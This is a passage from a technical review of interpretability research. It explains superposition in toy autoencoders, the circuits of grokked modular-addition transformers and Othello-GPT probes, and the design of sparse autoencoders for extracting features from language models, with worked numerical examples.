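Each entry of $x$ is a feature, usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back. The entries of $W^\top W$ are the dot products $W_i\cdot W_j$, so this one matrix shows every overlap. Training minimises the average of

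$$L=\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands in for how much a real task would depend on feature $i$.

The experimenters choose both the features and what the network must compute from them, neither of which is known for a language model. Because they supply the features, they can't have the wrong list. The network only has to copy its input, so it never has to compute anything new. Such an experiment can show that a condition is sufficient to produce superposition in the small network, but not whether the same condition produces it in a language model.

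Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $d$ most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same only if the features are nearly always active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when the features were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

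The loss explains why. For the network without a ReLU, it is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second measures the error from interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign, and storing more than $d$ features never reduces the loss. With the ReLU, if only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1, the interference terms become $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$. A negative dot product then adds no error, because the ReLU turns the negative false reading into zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive false readings too, though it also shrinks the true ones. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but they become less common as features become rarer.

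We can work out the smallest case by hand. It has two equally important features and one dimension, and each feature is active with probability $p$. If the network stores the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, the expected loss is the variance of the second, $p/3-p^2/4$. If it stores both features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, and the expected loss is $p^2/3$. Storing both gives a lower loss whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%. At $p=10\%$, the loss is about nine times lower.

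The two loss curves cross at this point, so the best arrangement changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues mapped the boundaries for this case by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. They found sharp transitions, which they called phase changes, between dropping a feature, overlapping it with another and giving it the whole dimension.

The boundaries depend on details of the set-up. Shi and colleagues point to Tom McGrath's calculation for the same network without a bias. In that network, if both features are important and often active, they can end up pointing the same way, so the network outputs a blend of the two for each. A network without a bias can't output a dropped feature's average value, so dropping a feature leaves a large error. With a bias, dropping one of two equal features does just as well as blending them.

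*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) tests the general pattern with a different toy model, which has a quadratic objective, and reports good qualitative agreement with the original diagrams. The most important features get a dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing is optimal in that model only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, which is above 3 when the feature is active less than 60% of the time.

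### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With hundreds of features, nobody can draw the arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues defined a number for the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, its dimensionality:

$$D_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one that the network does not represent scores 0. Two features in opposite directions each score $1/(1+1)=1/2$. Three features at 120 degrees to each other have dot products of $-1/2$, so each scores $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$. When the features are packed efficiently, the scores add up to the number of dimensions.

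In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these scores clustered at a few fractions. Elhage and colleagues matched each fraction to a shape: 3/4 to a tetrahedron, 2/3 to a triangle, 1/2 to an opposite pair, 2/5 to a pentagon and 3/8 to a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity.

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how points that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. But the network divides its features into perpendicular groups instead of spreading them evenly over the whole 30-dimensional space. With five equal features in three dimensions, for example, trained networks arranged three in a triangle on a plane, scoring 2/3 each, and two as a pair on the axis perpendicular to it, scoring 1/2 each, rather than the 3/5 each that might be expected. Features in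 different groups don't interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up on one input.

Unequal features distort the shapes, and a large enough difference produces a different arrangement. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon whose features were each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other four moved towards it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement was to represent the other four as two opposite pairs and leave the rarer feature out.

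Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was perhaps "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model. Later work supports this. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic objective favours one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes. The sharing of dimensions therefore seems more general than the particular polygons.

The overlaps also made the networks easier to attack. Small changes to many inputs, chosen so that their interference adds up, can produce a large error in one output. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this finding to attacks on real models, for which there are other explanations.

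The scores changed in jumps during training. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features jumped from one fraction to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. Another network had to fit six features, in two correlated groups of three, into three dimensions. It first found roughly the solution that a linear network would, then rearranged the features into an octahedron in distinct stages. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these, which their experiments make plausible but don't test.

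### Correlated features from real text

Most features in these networks were independent of each other, unlike features of text. But Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always appear together. Networks with enough dimensions placed these features at right angles. When dimensions were scarcer, networks placed them side by side, and in some cases merged a pair into one direction. Features that never appear together tended to point in opposite directions.

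Prieto and colleagues still supplied the features, but replaced the invented correlations between them with correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input records only which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of ReLU network, with widths of up to 1,000 dimensions, on 1.6 million of these inputs.

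Much of the interference in this network was constructive, whereas in the experiments with independent features it was noise to be removed. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network barely reconstructed it, with an $R^2$ near zero. On real passages the $R^2$ was above 0.5, because words that tend to appear with "Beatles" raised the reading. This context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

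One could also describe this network as storing a Beatles topic and guessing the word from it. The two descriptions differ on unusual inputs. A passage that mentions the Beatles in an unrelated context would give the network little information for guessing the word.

Constructive interference also allows smaller weights. To read every feature at full strength and filter out the noise, each $\|W_i\|^2$ has to be about 1, so the squares of all the weights add up to about the number of features, $m$. A network can instead project the input onto the $d$ directions along which the data vary most, as a linear network does. $W^\top W$ is then a projection matrix, and its diagonal entries, which are the $\|W_i\|^2$, add up to exactly $d$. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the sum is 1,000 instead of about 10,000. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared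 weights and so favours the projection. The projection is accurate only if most of the variation in the data lies in those $d$ directions, which is often nearly true of word counts.

Prieto and colleagues first tested the argument on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs that point in opposite directions. Six perpendicular pairs need six dimensions, so the network used the correlations when it had too few dimensions for the pairs. As the number of dimensions approached 12, the features became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

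The network trained on text also arranged its features according to their correlations when it had few dimensions. With 200 dimensions, related words formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, names and sports terms. With 800, the clusters were less distinct, but adding weight decay made them distinct again. Few dimensions and weight decay therefore both favour clustering. Researchers had already seen similar clusters in language models, which the account based on independent features does not predict.

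The months of the year form a circle for a related reason. "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". If the correlation between two months depended only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and fell off smoothly with distance, the two strongest patterns of variation, apart from a component that all the months share, would be a cosine and a sine wave with a period of one year. Month $k$ has the coordinates $\cos(2\pi k/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/12)$ in these patterns, which puts the twelve months on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the circle in the raw word data and again in the learned directions of a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions. Language models also contain such circles, and this experiment shows that co-occurrence alone can produce one.

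The arrangement also limits false readings. "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month barely changes that reading. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two were perpendicular.

Different words in one network can rely on different mechanisms. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, with 0.5 as the threshold for recovery. As the width grew, the directions for the months became perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw with correlated pairs of features, which overlap when space is short and separate when there is enough. Prieto and colleagues don't have a full mathematical account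 of when each mechanism dominates.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of space

The hidden layer in these networks has no ReLU, so it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer so that they could study neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to one feature when the features were active at least half the time. When the features were active 4% of the time or less, a pair of neurons represented each feature, and every neuron took part in several pairs. At frequencies in between, one network could contain both kinds of neuron.

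That experiment attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of space. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that they can also form when every feature could have a neuron to itself. An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses an autoencoder much like the original one, but without biases, with exactly one feature active on each input, and with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. While interference is small, the weight $W_{ik}$ from feature $i$ to neuron $k$ changes at a rate proportional to

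$$(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,W_{ik}-\lambda\,\text{sign}(W_{ik})$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The first term grows with the weight, while the second pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

With $d$ neurons, any two features have a $1/d$ chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and only the feature with the larger weight stays on the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, so both features stay and the neuron is polysemantic. With $m$ features, there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, and each has a $1/(2d)$ chance of ending up this way, so the expected number of polysemantic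 neurons is about $m^2/(4d)$. For 256 features, this is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. The networks that Lecomte and colleagues trained matched the formula fairly closely.

The result depends on the assumption that no two features are ever active together. If they sometimes were, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Unrelated features rarely coincide in real data, but over a long training run even rare coincidences might be enough to separate them. The experiment does show that one can't infer a shortage of space from the arrangement alone, because these accidental pairs point in opposite directions, just like the pairs in a network that is short of space.

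*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives further evidence that the starting point of training matters. Networks whose average bias started out negative developed far more neurons that each represent a single feature than networks whose average bias started at zero, and their losses were very similar. So at least in small networks, polysemantic neurons can sometimes be avoided with almost no increase in loss.

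### Splitting a network into experts

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. In place of one large MLP, a layer has several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave each expert its own small ReLU autoencoder of the kind described above and trained a router along with them.

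One experiment compared a single network with 20 dimensions against mixtures with the same total number of dimensions: four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, and twenty with one. All had to store 100 equally important features. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it stored per dimension. The single network used superposition heavily, while the mixtures stored about as many features as they had dimensions. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, which reduces the harm from overlap and means each expert needs to store only some of the features.

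Part of the difference may come from how small the experts were. One dimension has only two directions, so a one-dimensional expert can't arrange its features in a triangle or a pentagon. The comparison changed the number of experts and their size together, so it can't separate the two effects.

The single network also reconstructed the features more accurately than the mixtures did at every level of sparsity, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In these experiments, less overlap came with some loss of accuracy, although Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures might be easier to interpret without a loss of performance.

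In smaller networks where the router chose one expert per input, adding experts made the sharp boundaries between dropping, overlapping and separating a feature more gradual. When Chaudhari and colleagues initially set the router to send particular features to each expert, the expert usually gave only the most important of those features a direction free of overlap. With ordinary random starting weights instead, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap.

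### Tasks that require more than copying

Copying the input doesn't require the hidden neurons to compute anything. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their networks with a hidden ReLU tended to bypass it. In networks that also had a hidden bias, the bias kept every hidden neuron's value positive, so the ReLU had no effect.

They therefore trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Since $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, two neurons per feature are enough, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. They also found that the circuits for different features can overlap, so at least simple computation can happen in superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) extends the toy-model approach to interference in the weights between features.

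A task can also produce geometry unrelated to superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities to give the direction of one city from the other, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities appeared together more often than any other two. The learned activations nevertheless contained a map of the cities. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

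The network also used this map. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. Latitude and longitude are therefore the features here, and each city is a point described by their values. In the word network, the months themselves were the features, and they formed a circle because of the words they appeared with in text.

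## Experiments on small transformers trained on arithmetic and board games

The network that learned directions between cities had to learn latitude and longitude without being given them. Researchers have extended this kind of experiment to small transformers trained on arithmetic or on the moves of a board game. These networks also learn their own features, but the tasks have exact rules, so researchers can check the features against quantities they already understand.

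### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, sums wrap round as they do on a clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model's input is a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7. The model has 128 dimensions in its residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons.

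The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then produce the coordinates of the sum, which match two standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

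Finally, the output weights score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)=\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 7 is at 210 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

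With 113 numbers, the highest-scoring wrong answers come much closer to the correct answer's score of 1. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k=35$, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99, which nearly cancels its score at $k=14$. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

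Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements and ablations. The weights from the neurons to the scores are almost exactly a sum of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Each wave has its own direction in the neuron activations, and the cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$ explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activation along that direction. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Four networks with other random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

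So these features are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. However, representing each point on a circle takes two directions, and one could also count the pair as a single two-dimensional feature.

### Grokking and its progress measures

The network memorised its training data before it learned this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but nearly every other pair wrongly. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

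To find out whether the general method also appeared suddenly, Nanda and colleagues used the final network's five frequencies to define two measures they could compute at any point in training. They computed the restricted loss from only the parts of the scores that depend on $a+b$ at those frequencies, plus a constant. A fall in this loss means that the general method is improving. They computed the excluded loss on the training data after removing the five frequencies. Removing them barely affects a network that relies on memory, so a rise in this loss means that the network has started to use the general method on the training pairs.

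Training had three phases:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The general method therefore formed over thousands of steps in which test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only when the network removed the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the general one. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which penalises large weights. The general method fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks never grokked. With enough training data, the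 delay before test accuracy rose disappeared.

Researchers can define these measures only after they understand the final circuit, and the measures don't predict when the jump will come. They are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate tracks progress well in modular addition, but that modular multiplication needs a different measure, based on whether the weights favour sines or cosines.

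*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the frequencies emerge in networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron's random starting weights can be written as a mixture of all the frequencies. During training, a frequency grows fastest if it starts large and its input and output waves are already nearly aligned. Its lead widens until the neuron responds to almost nothing else. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for small starting weights and neurons that square their input. This process would explain why networks with different random starts end up with different frequencies.

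Their networks also grokked in stages, but the stages differed slightly. The weights were still growing when the test loss fell sharply, whereas in the transformer they had been shrinking since memorisation ended. The circuit also doesn't have to form from input to output. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer usually becomes visibly organised before the embeddings settle. Researchers are still studying why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves being useful for this task doesn't mean training must find them, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

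### Three accounts of the MLP layer

Nanda and colleagues identified the features that enter and leave the MLP layer. They described the step between them as multiplication, since the trigonometric identities multiply sines by cosines. Polynomials containing such products fitted most neurons well, and replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But a ReLU can't multiply two numbers, and the polynomials don't explain how a layer of ReLUs produces the products. They checked this step by running the network on every possible input.

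A later conjecture used the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

Several ReLUs together can approximate a square with straight segments, so the layer might compute two squares and subtract one from the other.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a third mechanism, found in a related transformer that adds modulo 59 and whose attention always gives equal weight to both numbers. Its MLP layer therefore receives the average of two points on a circle, and has to double the angle of that average. For 8 and 7 on the clock, the average lies at 225 degrees, halfway between 240 and 210. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock again.

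Each neuron has a preferred angle $\varphi$. It is active when the input's angle $\theta$ is within 90 degrees of $\varphi$, and its output points in the direction $2\varphi$. Suppose there are eight neurons, with preferred angles 45 degrees apart. For an input at 225 degrees, the neurons at 180, 225 and 270 degrees are active, with strengths 0.71, 1 and 0.71. Their outputs point to 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The outputs at 0 and 180 cancel, which leaves 90 degrees.

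With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}[\cos(\theta-\varphi)]\,\cos(2\varphi-wc)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(2\theta-wc)$$

Since $2\theta$ equals $w(a+b)$, the right-hand side is the score for answer $c$, up to a constant factor. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

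Averaging fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on the clock, because their average is at the centre and has no angle. By this account, the network's scores should be low for such pairs, but they hardly dropped. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which contributes most when the main wave fails. An analysis that kept only each neuron's largest component would have missed this second wave.

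Independent support for the idea that the neurons work as a group comes from He and colleagues. They trained a network with ReLUs, then replaced each ReLU with the absolute value or the square of its input, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used the input itself or its cube instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the same as guessing. A ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. When the preferred angles are evenly spread, the half-input terms cancel across neurons, so only the absolute values matter. Squaring doubles angles, as taking the absolute value does, because $\cos^2(\theta-\varphi)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\theta-2\varphi)$.

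Multiplying, squaring and summing over ReLUs can therefore all give the same result, which is why the earlier descriptions predicted the outputs so well. Researchers kept the sines and cosines in every revision but changed their explanation of how the layer combines them. Good predictions and successful ablations are thus stronger evidence for a layer's input and output features than for the operation that connects them.

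Yip and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether we understand the mechanism: we should be able to bound its error from the weights, without running every input. Their bound for the main network was 48% to 70%, far above the true error of 3% to 5%. They take this as a sign that their own account is incomplete too. If a layer of 512 neurons doing one sum still isn't fully explained, claims to have found the true primitives of a larger network need at least as much caution.

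### One algorithm or several

Researchers have also disagreed about whether all these networks use the same algorithm. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues distinguished the averaging method, which they called "pizza", from a "clock" algorithm, in which attention already computes the angle of the sum. Because the same task seemed to produce two algorithms, researchers had less reason to hope that similar networks learn similar circuits.

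Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the clock form doesn't arise in practice. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency, and the points filled a disc, as averaging predicts. This was true even of the "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus instead, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

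McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the variants share at a higher level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10, because no other number in that range has both remainders. The frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. At $k=14$, numbers that differ by 8 look almost alike, while at $k=35$ they look almost opposite, so the two frequencies together rule out more answers than either alone.

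This account predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues' networks matched that prediction. But networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. So the number of features depends on the architecture as well as the task, even for a task this simple.

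### Othello and the network's own categories

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million game transcripts, each containing only a list of moves such as "D3". It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly without receiving the rules or a picture of the board.

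Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Non-linear probes recovered the board, but linear ones did poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the network might contain the board in a non-linear form, or the probe might have computed the board itself. Interventions suggested that the network did contain the board. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to match a board with one disc flipped, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

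Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that the model did represent the board linearly. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Editing the model's activations along these directions also changed the moves it predicted.

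A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then $m\times t$, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so a network can represent both linearly without representing colour linearly. The relative labels also suit the task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours". The apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis came from the researchers' choice to label discs by colour.

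A re-analysis by Pranjal Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, compares the linear probe with a baseline that knows which player placed each disc but ignores every flip. When squares are labelled black, white or empty, the baseline gets 80% of them right and the probe gets 74%, so the probe's score gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "theirs" as the labels instead of black and white, the baseline reaches 81% and the probe 99%.

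Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features, so the result isn't specific to one architecture. How to count those features is still an open question. Most probes treat the state of each square, such as "D3 is mine", as a separate feature, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts. "D3 is mine" could therefore be counted as one feature or as a combination of two, just as "red cube" could be one feature or the pair "red" and "cube".

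### From small tasks to language models

Language models also seem to use waves for numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models their representation of a number as a helix, combining a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle of period 10 returns to the same point whenever the last digit repeats, so adding angles on it would give the last digit of a sum. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas the frequencies in the small networks vary with the random starting weights. The choice of 100 rests partly on the assumption that a model would follow base 10. Both kinds of network have wave-like features, but this doesn't establish that language models combine them as the small networks do.

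The method of analysis transfers less easily to language models. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyze one circuit in one layer, even though they could run the model on all 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to run them all. Finding out whether its features form as gradually as the addition circuit would require studying checkpoints from its own training.

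Garg compared published probes of language models with classifiers that receive only fragments of the input text. Llama-2's activations predicted the coordinates of places around the world much better than the letters in the places' names did, but for places within New York City, the activations did no better than the names. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94% to 98% accurate, but the text classifiers reached 92% to 98% because the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, were 97% accurate, while the text classifiers performed at chance.

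## Extracting features from language models with sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list a language model's features in advance, so researchers search for them in the activations that one layer produces on ordinary text. They look for a dictionary of directions that can rebuild each activation from a few entries. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns such a dictionary without labels. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made them popular for language models.

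### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into $m$ strengths, one per latent, and the decoder adds up one direction per latent in proportion to those strengths:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}(v_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\hat\varphi_i$$

The encoder direction $v_i$ detects latent $i$. The decoder direction $\hat\varphi_i$ is what the latent adds back, and it serves as an estimate of a feature direction $\varphi_i$. The offsets $b_i$ and $c$ are also learned. Usually $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimises the average of

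$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|\hat\varphi_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes strengths towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. When Cunningham and colleagues varied $\lambda$, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a clear best value. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse description.

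The penalty includes the lengths $\|\hat\varphi_i\|$ so that rescaling alone can't lower it. Without them, halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty, while the reconstruction and the number of active latents stayed the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula above. Other SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one, which has the same effect.

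The encoder is deliberately simple. More powerful algorithms can find sparse descriptions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these could recover features the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at detecting features.

### Three latents in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and an SAE has three latents with unit-length decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly in two ways: with latents 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4, or with latent 3 alone at strength 5. If $\lambda=1$, the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training favours latent 3.

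Making latent 3 slightly too weak lowers the loss further. At strength $s$, the loss is $(5-s)^2+s$, which is lowest at $s=4.5$. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). This bias is called shrinkage, and it affects every latent trained with this penalty.

An encoder with directions (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a bias of −0.5 on latent 3 only, produces this result. For (3, 4), the values before the ReLU are −1, −2 and 4.5, so only latent 3 is active. The same encoder does worse on (3, 0), which latent 1 could describe alone. The values are now 3, −6 and 1.3. Latent 3 is also active because its direction overlaps with latent 1's, so the reconstruction is (3.78, 1.04) instead of (3, 0).

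Two variants of the SAE address both problems. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In the example, we can set $k=1$ and remove the bias. Latent 3 then has strength 5 on (3, 4), latent 1 has strength 3 on (3, 0), and both reconstructions are exact. To test for shrinkage in real SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were on average higher than the encoder's strengths with the ordinary penalty, but not with TopK. The drawback is that TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the text.

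JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 2 on latent 3 removes the false reading of 1.8 on (3, 0) and keeps the true reading of 5 on (3, 4). It would also miss latent 3 whenever its true strength was only 1.5. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of this kind for *Gemma Scope 2*. Their penalty counts the active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate, and grows with the squared difference between that count and a target. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

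We can't tell from these changes whether latent 3 is a feature of the network, because the SAE would favour latent 3 even if the network had built (3, 4) by combining the first two features.

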